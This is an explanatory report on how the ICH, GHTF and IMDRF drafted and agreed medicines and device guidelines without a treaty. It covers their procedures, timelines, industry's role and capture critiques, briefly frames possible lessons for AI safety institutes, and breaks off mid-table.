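# How medicines and medical device regulators harmonized guidance without a treaty, and what AI safety institutes could borrow

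## What the medicines and device forums are and why regulators formed them

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) is an association in which medicines regulators and drug industry associations write technical guidelines on how to test, manufacture and monitor medicines. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) does similar work for medical devices, from thermometers to pacemakers. In 2011–2012 it replaced the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), an older partnership of device regulators and device makers. None of the three was set up by treaty. Their guidelines are agreed technical documents that do not bind a country until a national authority puts them into effect. Many authorities have done so, including some that did not help write them.

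### Why companies had to do the same work several times

Most countries forbid the sale of a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, a requirement called premarket authorization. *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation* (Umaru, Adeyemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the American requirement to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects after many women took it in pregnancy. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, the federal government could act only against adulterated and misbranded products. In response to thalidomide, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in 1962, which required companies to present evidence that a drug was safe and effective and to obtain approval before selling it. A review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, now typically lasts 6 to 10 months.

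Other jurisdictions set up their own approval systems. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines that go through a central procedure, and the European Commission then grants an authorization valid in every member state as well as Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. National agencies authorize most other medicines. Japan's health ministry runs a separate system. Device laws follow the same principle, but makers of riskier devices must show more before selling them, and the simplest devices often need no approval.

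The laws left each authority to decide what evidence it would accept, and the authorities decided differently. A company that wanted to sell one medicine in three regions could face three sets of requirements for animal studies, clinical trials and manufacturing data, and have to repeat tests in a slightly different form. As late as 1985 the FDA did not approve medicines on foreign trial data alone, so a company with good European results still needed American ones. Application formats also differed, and companies had to rearrange much the same results for each authority until ICH agreed in 2000 on the Common Technical Document, a single structure for applications.

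The repetition cost money, delayed sales, used up laboratory animals, and exposed trial volunteers to experiments whose main purpose was to satisfy another regulator. According to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a training text for patient advocates, the European Commission recognized that the differing requirements were an economic burden, and the American and Japanese authorities shared the concern.

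It is harder to say how heavy the burden was, because most of the people who describe it have a stake in the remedy. In the publication that ICH issued for its thirtieth anniversary in 2021, Thomas Cueni, then head of the international federation of drug manufacturers, blames conflicting national requirements for development times that ran to decades. Toshiyoshi Tominaga, a former vice-chair of ICH's assembly, credits the guidelines with ending duplicate country-by-country studies, so that companies can now use one set of data to win approval from several authorities. Neither offers a measurement. Drug development was slow for many other reasons, and it remains slow, so Cueni probably claims too much. But there is good support for the narrower point that companies ran some trials only because an authority would not accept another country's.

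### How the three forums began

The European Community began aligning its members' medicines rules in the 1980s as it moved toward a single market, according to an EMA history of ICH. Plans for similar alignment with the United States and Japan took shape in 1989 at a World Health Organization (WHO) conference of drug regulators in Paris. In April 1990, the European drug industry's federation, EFPIA, hosted ICH's founding meeting in Brussels.

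ICH had six founders, a regulator and an industry association from each region:

- the European Commission and EFPIA;
- the FDA and the association now called PhRMA, for the United States;
- the health ministry and the Japan Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, for Japan.

The associations represented research-based companies, which develop new medicines rather than generic copies. The WHO, Canada, the European Free Trade Association (through Switzerland) and the international manufacturers' federation attended as non-voting observers. In an answer to Parliament recorded in Hansard (1999), a British minister described the result as a "joint regulatory/industry project" meant to bring new medicines to patients "with a minimum of delay".

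For its first 25 years ICH was a conference, the International Conference on Harmonisation, with a steering committee and a series of large public meetings. On 23 October 2015 it became a non-profit association under Swiss law and replaced "Conference" with "Council" in its name. It has a permanent secretariat, but its members supply most of the technical work. ICH reported that 759 technical experts sat in its 34 working groups in May 2021.

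The device forum started with even less structure. Regulators and manufacturers from the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan conceived the GHTF in 1992. IMDRF's *GHTF Archives* lists its aims as improving patient safety and widening access to effective devices. They set up study groups on separate aspects of regulation but appointed no formal committee to run them. According to IMDRF's *GHTF Organisational Structure*, the chair, an FDA official, created an advisory group of regulators in 1998 to give the work some direction. In 1999 the members failed to agree on operating procedures that the FDA had drafted. Manufacturers commented on the draft but had no part in writing it. A joint group of regulators and industry members then wrote new procedures, which the GHTF accepted in September 2000, after some eight years without agreed written rules for developing and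 approving documents. A steering committee first met in early 2001.

Regulators alone formed its successor, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The idea dates from February 2011, according to *IMDRF (International Medical Device Regulators Forum)*, a page from Japan's medicines and devices agency, PMDA. On 6–7 October 2011, officials from the five GHTF authorities met in Ottawa with the WHO and counterparts from Brazil and China. Their outcome statement (IMDRF, 2011) put the new forum under a management committee of regulatory officials. This ended the industry's place in the leadership, though working groups could still draw on outside experts. The GHTF closed in November 2012. *GHTF Says Final Goodbyes, Shutters Website* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that it took its website down at the same time, which broke every existing link to its guidance. The IMDRF then hosted the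 documents and promised to keep them up to date.

### What they have produced

ICH sorts its guidelines into four areas. Its anniversary publication, whose preface speaks of "nearly 70", gives this breakdown for mid-2021:

| Area | Subject | Final guidelines | In preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Manufacture, control and stability of products and ingredients | 24 | 2 |
| Efficacy | Design, conduct, safety and reporting of clinical trials | 21 | 3 |
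| Safety | Nonclinical test strategies and methods, including animal studies | 15 | 1 |
| Multidisciplinary | Shared formats, a medical dictionary, electronic standards | 7 | 4 |
| Total | | 67 | 10 |

Later counts differ, depending on what they include. Citeline's *ICH Guidelines* reports that a 2024 study of how authorities apply the guidelines covered 64 of them, while an EFPIA factsheet gives a total of more than 160. The factsheet doesn't explain its number, which may count revisions, annexes and question-and-answer documents separately. A figure near 70 is safer for distinct guidelines in 2021, and ICH has since added to and revised them. In June 2026 its assembly, which by then had 25 members and 43 observers, adopted an annex on newer kinds of clinical trial, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*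 (2026). On 26 November 2026 ICH published a final guideline on stability testing (testing how long a medicine keeps its quality in storage). RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026) notes that regulators can now implement it.

Guidelines on narrow subjects can have wide effects. ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, first issued in 1996, sets out what investigators, monitors, sponsors and ethics boards each have to do in a trial. Tominaga considers it the guideline with the greatest effect on health, partly because researchers with no commercial product also adopted it.

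The GHTF left dozens of guidance documents. According to BSI, a British standards and certification company, they covered the evaluation of devices before sale, surveillance afterwards, quality systems, auditing and clinical studies. Gaffney, writing for a professional society of regulatory specialists, called the task force arguably the most successful attempt to harmonize device standards and noted that countries outside it often adopted its guidance.

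### What "without a treaty" means

ICH claims little legal force for its guidelines. One guideline covers the safety studies, many of them in animals, that should support trials in people. A notice on the cover of the version in ICH (2000) describes the finished text as "recommended for adoption" by the American, European and Japanese regulators. The American regulator, the FDA, published an earlier draft as *International Conference on Harmonisation; Draft Guideline on the Timing of Nonclinical Studies* (1997), which likewise described the purpose as to "recommend international standards". ICH's Articles of Association, as quoted in The Embassy of Good Science's *ICH Guidelines*, begin its mission with "to make recommendations".

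Regulators that adopt an ICH guideline are "expected to implement" it, in the words of EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*, and ICH's Articles have included that commitment since 2015. They make it to each other as members of a Swiss association. No parliament ratifies it, no international court hears complaints about it, and ICH has no legal sanction against a government whose regulator breaks it. Regulators use their existing powers under national or European law both to take part in ICH and to put its guidelines into effect.

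Those powers are also why companies take the guidelines seriously. A manufacturer that departs from a guideline breaks no international rule, but it must persuade the regulator that its own evidence is as good. The regulator helped write the guideline and can keep the product off the market. The forum has no such power itself, so its guidelines get their force from the regulators that belong to it.

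In ICH and the IMDRF, the officials who agree on a text come from the agencies that will later judge products by it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private standards body, also publishes documents that nobody has to follow, but its members are national standards organizations, which generally do not decide whether a medicine may be sold. Treaty bodies differ more from the forums. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, are governments that have accepted obligations under international law and can bring formal cases against each other.

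The forums and the standards bodies also divide work between them. In 2006, ICH decided to develop technical specifications with standards organizations instead of alone, so that hospitals and other health services could use the same data formats as regulators. The first product, a guide to the electronic reporting of suspected side effects, reached final agreement within ICH in 2012.

The forums' documents use two words for their goal. Harmonization means making requirements the same, while convergence means bringing them closer over time as national laws stay different. The IMDRF promised harmonization in its 2011 founding statement, uses both words in its description of itself, and now mentions only convergence in the mission on its front page. Convergence describes the practice better. Umaru and colleagues argue that even harmonization, as regulators practise it, aligns core scientific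 standards and leaves room for local priorities. A shared ICH guideline can spare a company a second trial, but they add that regulators who share one can still reach different decisions about the same medicine, because their legal duties and tolerance for risk differ and some of them want local data.

How did documents that no country had to accept become part of ordinary regulation in so many countries, and which parts of the arrangement would work for AI institutes? These are public bodies that governments have set up to test advanced AI systems and advise on their safety. Their international network, which also has no treaty behind it, published its first joint best-practice document in July 2026. Medicines and device regulators' guidelines draw much of their weight from the regulators' power to approve or forbid products, and most AI institutes have no such power over models.

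## How the forums draft and agree a guideline

An ICH guideline goes through five steps. Regulators and companies write the text together, then regulators alone decide whether to adopt it. ICH's assembly, which includes every member, chooses the topics and adopts the guidelines. The management committee, a smaller group of regulators and industry associations, supervises the work between the assembly's twice-yearly meetings.

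For ICH's first two decades, outsiders could see little of this process. In September 2013, RAPS's *ICH Looks to Increase Transparency of its Activities* described ICH as "something of an opaque organization" that released no minutes, transcripts or webcasts of its meetings. That year ICH published a guide to its whole procedure and began posting agendas and work plans.

### Choosing a topic

Any member or observer may propose a topic, and ICH considers the proposals once a year. The FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), a staff manual, gives the schedule. The management committee sets its criteria at the autumn meeting, and the secretariat then calls for proposals, usually with a deadline in early December. Proposers brief a subcommittee in January. Each party on the management committee ranks the proposals, and in March the committee adds up the rankings and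 settles its recommendations. The assembly decides at its spring meeting.

In principle, every member, including industry associations, has to agree before work starts. If they can't agree, the regulatory members may approve a topic by majority vote after considering the other members' views in good faith. ICH reported that, as of 2021, every topic had started by consensus. The ranking probably helps, because unpopular proposals drop out before the assembly sees them. Swissmedic reports that a multi-year ICH roadmap, still in preparation in June 2026, will include a new way of selecting topics.

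Once the assembly approves a topic, an informal working group writes a concept paper setting out the problem, the questions the guideline should settle, and a timetable. ICH's target for writing the paper is 60 days. The group may also have to write a business plan on costs, benefits and regulatory feasibility, due within 30 days of the concept paper's approval.

ICH does not always meet these targets. The assembly chose the latest revision of the good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), in June 2019 (Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, 2020, *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process*). The group finished its concept paper and business plan that November, after five months instead of three (RAPS, *ICH updates after Singapore assembly meeting*). ICH also announced a guideline on real-world evidence, meaning data from ordinary medical care, twice in one year, first in May (Eglovitch,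 2025, *ICH announces new topics, draft guidelines for consultation*) and again in November (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols*).

After the management committee approves the concept paper, the same people usually carry on as the expert working group, which can have up to 25 members. The three founding regulators must each send one or two experts. Other parties can generally send one but don't have to.

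A rapporteur and a regulatory chair lead the group. The rapporteur runs the drafting and tries to reconcile scientific differences. The rapporteur usually comes from the party that proposed the topic, which may be an industry association. The regulatory chair always comes from a regulator on the management committee, and keeps the group to its scope and deadlines. ICH added the regulatory chair after its 2015 reform so that rapporteurs could concentrate on the science.

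### Steps 1 to 4

In Step 1 the experts write a technical document, which they can debate in person mainly during ICH's two meeting weeks a year. When they agree on a text, each party's lead expert signs it on the party's behalf.

That signature is a serious commitment for a regulator. FDA experts consult colleagues from the other affected offices during drafting, and they need approval from the agency's senior scientists in the field before they sign. Designated officials then get two weeks to review the text. During final clearance, reviewing offices can still ask for policy changes to ordinary FDA guidance, but the FDA allows only minor editorial changes to an ICH guideline, because anything larger would need the approval of every ICH party again. Agencies therefore have to settle their internal disputes before then.

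At Step 2a, the whole assembly, including industry, accepts the technical document. At Step 2b, the regulatory members alone adopt it as a draft guideline and release it for public comment.

In Step 3 each regulator consults the public under its own rules. The FDA announces the draft in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and EMA publishes it on its website. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, collected comments on one recent draft by email for the ICH working group and did not plan to publish a full response. People in countries outside ICH can send comments to its secretariat. For companies with no seat in the process, Step 3 is the main chance to influence a guideline, and most comment through an industry association, according to ISPE's *ICH Quality Guidelines*, an article from a society of pharmaceutical engineers.

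The experts may have a lot of comments to read. In February 2026, EMA published a 145-page list of comments on a draft revision of the quality part of the Common Technical Document, the shared format for applications (*ICH M4Q(R2): List of comments published*, 2026).

The working group reviews the comments and revises the text. According to EUPATI, industry experts still take part in the discussion, but a regulator takes over as rapporteur if an industry expert has held the role. When the group agrees on a final version, only the regulators' experts sign it, according to Lindstrom and colleagues, who worked for the European Commission and EMA. The FDA's manual describes the signatories more loosely as "each party's topic lead." At Step 4 the regulatory members of the assembly adopt the guideline, and at Step 5 each authority implements it.

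| Step | What happens | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts complete a technical document | Lead experts of all parties in the working group |
| 2a | The assembly accepts the technical document | All members, including industry |
| 2b | The text becomes a draft guideline | Regulatory members |
| 3 | The public comments and the experts revise | Regulators' lead experts |
| 4 | The text becomes a final guideline | Regulatory members |

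### When experts disagree

ICH expects the working group to settle its own disagreements. The rapporteur and the regulatory chair try to reconcile the experts. If they can't reach agreement, the chair takes the question to the management committee as early as possible. The chair also decides, in consultation with the rapporteur, when to record conflicting positions, and deals with any expert who disrupts the group.

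Much of the bargaining is less formal. Officials writing in ICH's anniversary publication describe conversations after hours and coffee breaks timed so that a delegation can confer. On evenings during a meeting week, members and observers gather in caucuses to compare what they have heard from the working groups. A management committee representative who learns of a deadlock can then approach a counterpart from the organization that supplies the group's rapporteur or chair. If that fails, the full committee takes up the dispute. As a last resort, the assembly can put a guideline to a vote of its regulatory members only.

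These officials had spent years in ICH and were writing for its anniversary, so they naturally emphasize goodwill. Experts can also reach consensus by leaving a hard question open or wording the answer loosely, and a list of unanimous decisions would not show whether they had done so.

One dispute did become public, over Q12, a guideline on how companies manage changes to a medicine after its approval. Critics objected that the proposals did not fit the law in some ICH regions, including the European Union. Citeline's *Differences Put Aside As ICH Finalizes Guide On Post Approval Changes* reports that ICH nevertheless adopted the guideline in Singapore in November 2019. That was five years and two months after ICH's old steering committee agreed on 9 September 2014 to start the work, a decision covered in Pink Sheet's *ICH Q12 to Foster Post-Approval Change Management*.

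### Revisions, questions and answers, and maintenance

VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH Website* (2017) lists the formal procedure described above and three others for changes that don't need a new guideline: revisions, questions and answers, and maintenance. All four begin with a concept paper, and some also need a business plan.

ICH revises a guideline when the science in it has gone out of date or when ICH wants to add material. The experts go through the same five steps as for a new guideline, so the revision procedure saves little time. The revised guideline keeps the old code and adds a revision number, so E6(R3) is the third revision of E6.

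Implementation working groups draft question-and-answer documents to help regulators and companies interpret existing guidelines. RAPS's *ICH Offers Updates on New Members* reports that one such group worked on S9, which covers the laboratory and animal studies for cancer medicines. If the answers add substantial new guidance, ICH puts them out for public comment. Otherwise, ICH can adopt them directly.

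Maintenance suits guidelines built around lists of numbers. Q3C, for instance, sets limits for solvents left over from manufacturing. When new toxicity data justify a new limit, experts can revise that entry without reopening the rest of the guideline.

### How ICH rewrote its stability guideline

Companies set a medicine's shelf life and storage instructions using stability tests, which expose the medicine to heat, humidity, light and other conditions. ICH adopted its first stability guideline, Q1A, in 1993, making it one of the first guidelines ICH finished. ICH later added supplements on exposure to light, new dosage forms, ways to test fewer samples, and the evaluation of data. A separate guideline, Q5C, covered biological products, such as therapeutic proteins.

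By 2020 the collection was hard to use. Its concept paper, quoted in *ICH releases overhauled stability guideline for consultation* (Eglovitch, 2025), described "uncertainty around how they should work together". Companies often could not tell which parts of Q1 applied to a biological product. In November 2020 most members of an ICH discussion group on quality ranked stability and product specifications as their top priorities for revision.

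In 2022, ICH decided to revise the stability guidelines, according to GMP Publishing's *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline*. The experts kept to the schedule set that year and had a draft in April 2025. It was a complete rewrite, 108 pages long with 18 sections and three annexes, and five times the length of the guideline it started from. Sources differ on how many documents it merged. Eglovitch says five. The FDA's *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), the notice that opened the American consultation, lists six (Q1A to Q1E and Q5C). EMA's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products* also includes Q1F, for a total of seven.

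The draft also covered products that the older guidelines left out, including vaccines and cell and gene therapies. It added material on statistical analysis and novel excipients (new inactive ingredients in a medicine).

The assembly endorsed the draft of ICH's *Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025) on 11 April 2025, and ICH issued it on 17 April. Most regulators took comments until the end of July, according to *ICH: New Guideline for Stabilities* (2025). The FDA did not publish its notice until 24 June, almost ten weeks after ICH issued the draft, and accepted comments until 25 August. The agency warns in its own manual that such long delays hold up the working group and "can undermine the good will and trust" that cooperation depends on.

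*Industry wants clarity on scope of ICH stability testing guideline* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that American companies wanted to know exactly which products the guideline covered and when they should test medicines still in development. The engineers' society ISPE asked the drafters to explain terms that readers might understand differently. These requests came from people who would have to design tests around the guideline.

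The experts then took almost 15 months to finish. The assembly adopted the guideline at its meeting in Prague on 17–18 November 2026, GMP Publishing reports. The next day, ICH announced that it would be published "in the coming weeks", according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*. The guideline was published on 26 November. The final version is still a single consolidated guideline, with "several modifications" to the 2025 draft, according to RAPS.

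| Stage of the Q1 revision | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From first priority to decision | November 2020 to 2022 | 14–25 months |
| Concept paper and Step 1 | 2022 to 11 April 2025 | 27–39 months |
| Release of the Step 2 draft | 11 to 17 April 2025 | 6 days |
| Step 3, public comment | 17 April to 25 August 2025 | 4 months |
| Step 3, revision, and Step 4 | 25 August 2025 to 17–18 November 2026 | Almost 15 months |
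| Publication | 26 November 2026 | About 8 days later |

Public comment took up little of the total time. Most of it went on drafting and redrafting, even though ICH had agreed on the subject several times before.

### How long other guidelines took

Q1 was not unusually slow. The revision of the good clinical practice guideline ran from June 2019 until the assembly adopted it in January 2025, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2025). RAPS's *ICH recaps progress made over past year* reports that the revision of E8, which sets out general principles for clinical studies, took four years and ended in October 2021.

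| Guideline | Work began | Adopted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E6(R3), good clinical practice | June 2019 | January 2025 | 5 years 7 months |
| Q12, changes after approval | September 2014 | November 2019 | 5 years 2 months |
| Q1, stability testing | 2022 | November 2026 | About 4–5 years |
| E8(R1), clinical studies in general | About 2017 | October 2021 | 4 years |

These are large and prominent guidelines, and a narrower one might take less time. The pandemic also disrupted ICH's meetings and slowed some of the work. Still, a major guideline can reasonably be expected to take four to five and a half years.

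ICH used to be quicker. It produced nearly 30 guidelines in its first decade and fewer than 40 in the next two combined. The founders could start with the obvious subjects, and later working groups have spent much of their time revising those first guidelines. That may explain the slowdown better than the growth in membership does, although each new member is another party that has to agree. ICH now hopes that software will help. In 2025 it set up a task force to work out what a shared digital platform for developing guidelines would need, and in June 2026 the assembly approved the task force's report for publication.

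### How the device forums draft

Standing study groups of regulators and manufacturers drafted the GHTF's documents. There were eventually five groups, one for each of its main subjects. A group wrote a working draft, released it as a proposed document for comment, revised it and submitted it for endorsement, which the steering committee handled from 2001. Because the groups were permanent, each produced a series of related documents. The group on evaluation before sale, for example, wrote about what makes a device safe, how to sort devices by risk, and what evidence a manufacturer should supply.

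The IMDRF keeps the same sequence of drafts but sets up each working group for a particular task. Work begins with a new work item proposal, which explains why regulators need a document and what it should cover. The management committee, made up entirely of regulators, decides whether to accept the proposal. A working group then writes a draft, and the committee releases it for public consultation, typically for about two months. The group revises the draft in response to the comments, and the committee approves the final version by consensus.

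IMDRF's committee can publish a guideline without the agreement of any company or association, whereas industry associations have to accept the text at ICH's Step 2a. Manufacturers' experts can sit in some IMDRF working groups, and anyone can comment on a draft.

### The machine learning guidance

The IMDRF's guidance on machine learning started outside the forum. Machine learning software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and manufacturers use it in devices that read scans or warn that a patient is getting worse. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA published ten guiding principles of "good machine learning practice" for developing these devices. The three regulators suggested that the IMDRF and standards bodies could build on the list.

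The IMDRF already had a working group on the subject. Its first product, in May 2022, was a set of definitions, so that regulators would at least mean the same thing by the same words. It then turned to the three agencies' principles. The forum put a draft out for consultation from early July to the end of August 2024 and published the final document, numbered N88, in January 2025. It asks developers to:

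1. understand the device's intended use, and draw on several kinds of expertise throughout its life;
2. follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security;
3. evaluate the device on data that represent the patients it is for;
4. keep training data separate from test data;
5. choose suitable reference standards, meaning the "right answers" against which they measure the model;
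6. fit the model's design to the available data and the intended use;
7. assess how well people and the device perform together;
8. test the device under clinically relevant conditions;
9. give users clear and essential information;
10. monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining them.

The IMDRF kept the same number of principles and most of their substance. Its changes included moving the device's intended use into the first principle and rewording the fifth.

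### Speed, precision and who holds the pen

The IMDRF took about seven months to turn its public draft on machine learning into a final text, while ICH took 19 months to do the same for Q1. One example from each forum isn't enough to show which procedure is faster, and most of the difference is probably because the IMDRF was revising ten short principles and ICH more than a hundred pages of test requirements. The machine learning principles became an IMDRF document more than three years after the three agencies' first version, although they changed little in that time.

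The longer ICH text is also far more exact. Under the older stability guideline, Q1A(R2), a company applying to sell an ordinary medicine would normally test at least three batches stored at 25 °C and 60% relative humidity, and submit at least 12 months of results. A reviewer can check each of those numbers. The machine learning guidance calls for data that represent the intended patients but does not specify how many patients or hospitals to include, or how closely the data must match, so two regulators could accept the principle and still disagree about whether the same device meets it.

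That vagueness was useful in some ways, because regulators in 2021 had seen few devices that changed through retraining, whereas chemists had decades of experience with stability tests before 1993. If regulators had set numbers in 2021, they would have had little evidence for them and would soon have had to revise the text. The principles gave later, more detailed guidance a starting point. But a company cannot design a test from them alone, and has to ask each regulator what it will accept.

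In ICH, a group of regulators and industry experts drafts the guideline up to Step 2, and an industry expert can lead the writing. Regulators then take over, but by that point the structure and most of the technical choices are in place, and they seldom start again. In the IMDRF, regulators decide whether to write a document and whether to publish it. On machine learning, three of them had also written the first version, which the other members then edited.

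## What part industry plays in each forum

Industry associations help write ICH's guidelines but cannot vote on the final text. They were the regulators' equal partners in the GHTF but have no seat in the IMDRF.

| | ICH | GHTF | IMDRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Experts from regulators and industry associations | Study groups of regulators and manufacturers | Working groups of regulators, some with outside experts |
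| Who decides on the final text | Regulatory members | A steering committee of regulators and industry | A management committee of regulators |
| Who pays | At first the industry founders, for the secretariat; under the 2015 reform, all members through fees | The organization in the chair supplied the secretariat | The regulator in the chair supplies the secretariat |

### Why ICH's founders gave companies a seat

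*Has a Regulatory Putsch Been Overlooked in the Distractions of Summer?*, a column in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, cites ICH's official history for the view that the push for harmonization came from companies tired of repeating expensive tests. In *The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks* (2011), the legal scholar Ayelet Berman, who interviewed people involved in ICH, gives more of the credit to the European Commission. Berman writes that the Commission had to persuade companies that they would benefit. Many companies did not yet worry much about development costs, and some managers cared more about immediate cash flow. European firms that had slowly worked their way into Japan's closed market did not want to make entry easier for competitors. The industry associations nevertheless backed the project from the start.

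The European Commission already had a model for involving industry, because European regulators had regularly discussed drafts with EFPIA, the European industry federation, when aligning their countries' medicines rules. ICH went further and gave industry permanent seats. Its founders chose not to work through the WHO partly because the WHO could not have offered companies that position.

Regulators also needed what companies knew. According to Berman, companies carried out about 95% of drug development, and most regulators first heard of a new medicine when its maker applied to sell it. Multinational companies knew best where national requirements conflicted, because they had to meet all of them. The FDA was reluctant to negotiate with industry at first, but changed its position at a time when AIDS activists and politicians were attacking it for slow approvals and it was badly short of money.

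### Seats, votes and money in ICH

In ICH's first two decades, regulators and industry held equal numbers of seats on the steering committee and in the working groups. Either side could propose a topic, and decisions required consensus. Only regulators signed the final guideline, but they could agree to send the text out for another consultation if an industry association objected strongly.

The international manufacturers' federation, IFPMA, also ran ICH's secretariat in Geneva, with money from the three founding industry associations. Berman points out that American and European rules let company employees advise regulators at home but leave the decisions to officials. In her view, industry therefore had more power in ICH than would have been legal or appropriate in a domestic committee.

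ICH reduced industry's role at a meeting in Fukuoka, Japan, in June 2012. Its new governance principles let the three founding regulators start work on a topic without industry's support. *ICH to Minimize Role of Industry in Harmonization Process* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that only regulators would chair working groups from then on, although an industry expert could still be rapporteur. ICH planned to appoint the first regulatory chairs that September, so the role of regulatory chair predates the 2015 reform. The principles also included a procedure for breaking deadlocks.

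All six founding parties, including the three industry associations, agreed to this change, so the Applied Clinical Trials column went too far in likening it to a "putsch". ICH said the change merely highlighted the regulators' longstanding responsibility for public health.

According to *Revised ICH process* (2012), a note by the consultancy NSF Health Sciences, the European Commission insisted on the new rules because of the Mediator affair. Mediator was a diabetes drug made by the French company Servier. A preliminary official inspection suggested that France's regulator had tolerated the drug despite serious risks because industry had influenced its decisions. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018) also discusses the French inquiry alongside ICH's decision to stop industry members from chairing working groups. The timing fits, although ICH did not mention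 Mediator in the parts of its announcement quoted by the trade press.

The 2015 reform went further. One aim was to separate the regulators' decisions more clearly from industry's contribution, and another was to make ICH less dependent on industry money, according to Lindström-Gommers (2016), in *ICH Reform*, a presentation by the Commission official who then chaired ICH's assembly. Industry members may now:

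- vote in the assembly on some matters other than final guidelines;
- appoint experts to working groups whose guidelines will affect them;
- stand for election to the management committee, where the three founding associations have permanent seats.

In return, ICH expects them to support compliance with its guidelines.

The reform also provided for membership fees from every member. While the management committee worked out the amounts, its permanent members (five regulators and the three founding industry associations) covered the cost of running ICH. The committee expected the assembly to approve the fees in November 2016. Members also pay for their own attendance at meetings. Industry associations still help to fund ICH because they are members, but the secretariat no longer depends on them alone.

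Companies still supply much of the expertise. EFPIA has more than 60 experts in over 30 ICH groups, and two of them were rapporteurs in September 2024. IFPMA is now an observer without a vote, but its *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)* reports more than 40 IFPMA experts and alternates in over 20 groups.

### Why regulators ended the GHTF partnership

Companies had a stronger position in the GHTF. Anne Trimmer, its vice chair in 2011 and the chief executive of Australia's medical technology association, wrote that industry associations had taken part "on an equal footing with regulators", as Diagnostic Imaging reported. *Members Only*, a column from the time in the trade magazine MPO, suggests that industry's full membership may have made European markets more willing to adopt the task force's recommendations.

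The regulators decided in February 2011 to continue without industry. A GHTF spokesperson said that the meeting on the forum's future "had been foreshadowed and was not unexpected". But in a joint statement, the main device associations of Europe, the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia called the decision unilateral and complained that regulators had made it "without advance consultation". They also asked the regulators to preserve the GHTF's documents. Three associations of imaging companies said in a separate statement, published by DITTA, that they "sincerely regret" the decision and that industry should have an important role in whatever came next.

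The regulators said they made the change because the GHTF had already produced a general model for regulating devices, and they now wanted detailed guidance on putting it into practice. They expected to do this faster in a forum led by regulators, with advice from industry, health professionals, academics and consumers. The Commission's Jacqueline Minor told a conference, "After 20 years, time for a change" (Gaffney, 2012, *Regulators, Industry Discuss Potential Impact of IMDRF*).

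The IMDRF's first five projects partly support that explanation. They were an exchange of safety reports between authorities, a shared audit program, a list of recognized standards, a common format for applications, and a system of unique identification codes for devices. Regulators had good reason to run the first two themselves, because they concerned regulators' own warnings and inspections. But manufacturers would have to prepare the applications and put the codes on their devices, so the new agenda does not fully explain why they lost their seats.

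Regulators also wanted more countries to take part. Brazil joined the IMDRF early, and China and Russia were considering membership by October 2012. Industry speakers at the same conference acknowledged that few developing countries had adopted GHTF guidance. But the GHTF could have expanded without removing companies. The imaging companies had asked for more countries to take part, and ICH later admitted many new regulators while keeping its industry members.

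Criticism that regulators were too close to industry was also growing. SRA's *The future of the new GHTF*, a trade publication, gives this criticism and the growing importance of the work as possible reasons for the decision. European officials had already begun to hold some meetings on devices without industry, and the Commission, which belonged to both forums, reportedly pushed for ICH's new rules a year later. This suggests that the criticism played a part, but the evidence is circumstantial because the regulators' public explanations did not mention regulatory capture.

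Company representatives at the 2012 conference worried about losing access. Shamiram Feinglass of the device maker Zimmer accepted that regulators sometimes need to negotiate in private, but added, "At some point, the door needs to be open." Paul Brooks of BSI, the standards company, warned that secrecy makes companies suspicious. Philippe Auclair of Abbott, another manufacturer, conceded that industry's influence "doesn't stop behind closed doors".

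Auclair was probably right. Companies can still lobby each national authority and answer public consultations. A regulators-only committee stops them from blocking a text, but it may make their influence harder for outsiders to see. Minor said regulators would need governments to change laws in some cases, and by excluding industry the regulators gave up a potentially useful ally.

### The claim that ICH lowered safety standards

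Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, and it can happen without bribery or any other crime. *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (Berman, 2017) describes two forms it can take when officials write standards. In information capture, regulators depend on companies for facts and gradually adopt their preferences. In representational capture, regulators hear mainly from one side. Early ICH was vulnerable to both because companies held most of the data and patients had no seat.

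The best-known critics are the sociologist John Abraham and his co-author Tim Reed, who studied the toxicology guidelines that ICH wrote in the 1990s. *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* concluded that ICH had lowered the standards for testing drugs. Abraham and Reed argued that regulators and companies had used the language of innovation to present weaker tests as a benefit to patients. They reviewed the scientific literature and found no support for ICH's claim that the changes preserved safety. *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003) examined tests of whether a drug can cause cancer.

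Abraham also criticized ICH guidelines on clinical trials. The main changes in dispute, drawn from his work and Berman's summary of it, were these:

| Subject | Stricter earlier practice | ICH guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum treatment of patients in trials before a first application | 12 months | 6 months |
| Long-term cancer studies in animals | Rats and mice | Rats, with a shorter test that could replace the mouse study |
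| Timing of cancer studies | The FDA required them for drugs that patients would take for more than 3 months | Companies could give a drug to trial patients for over 3 months, or even 6, before completing them |
| Urgent reports of side effects | Most agencies also wanted some reports of expected reactions | Generally not needed for expected or non-serious reactions |

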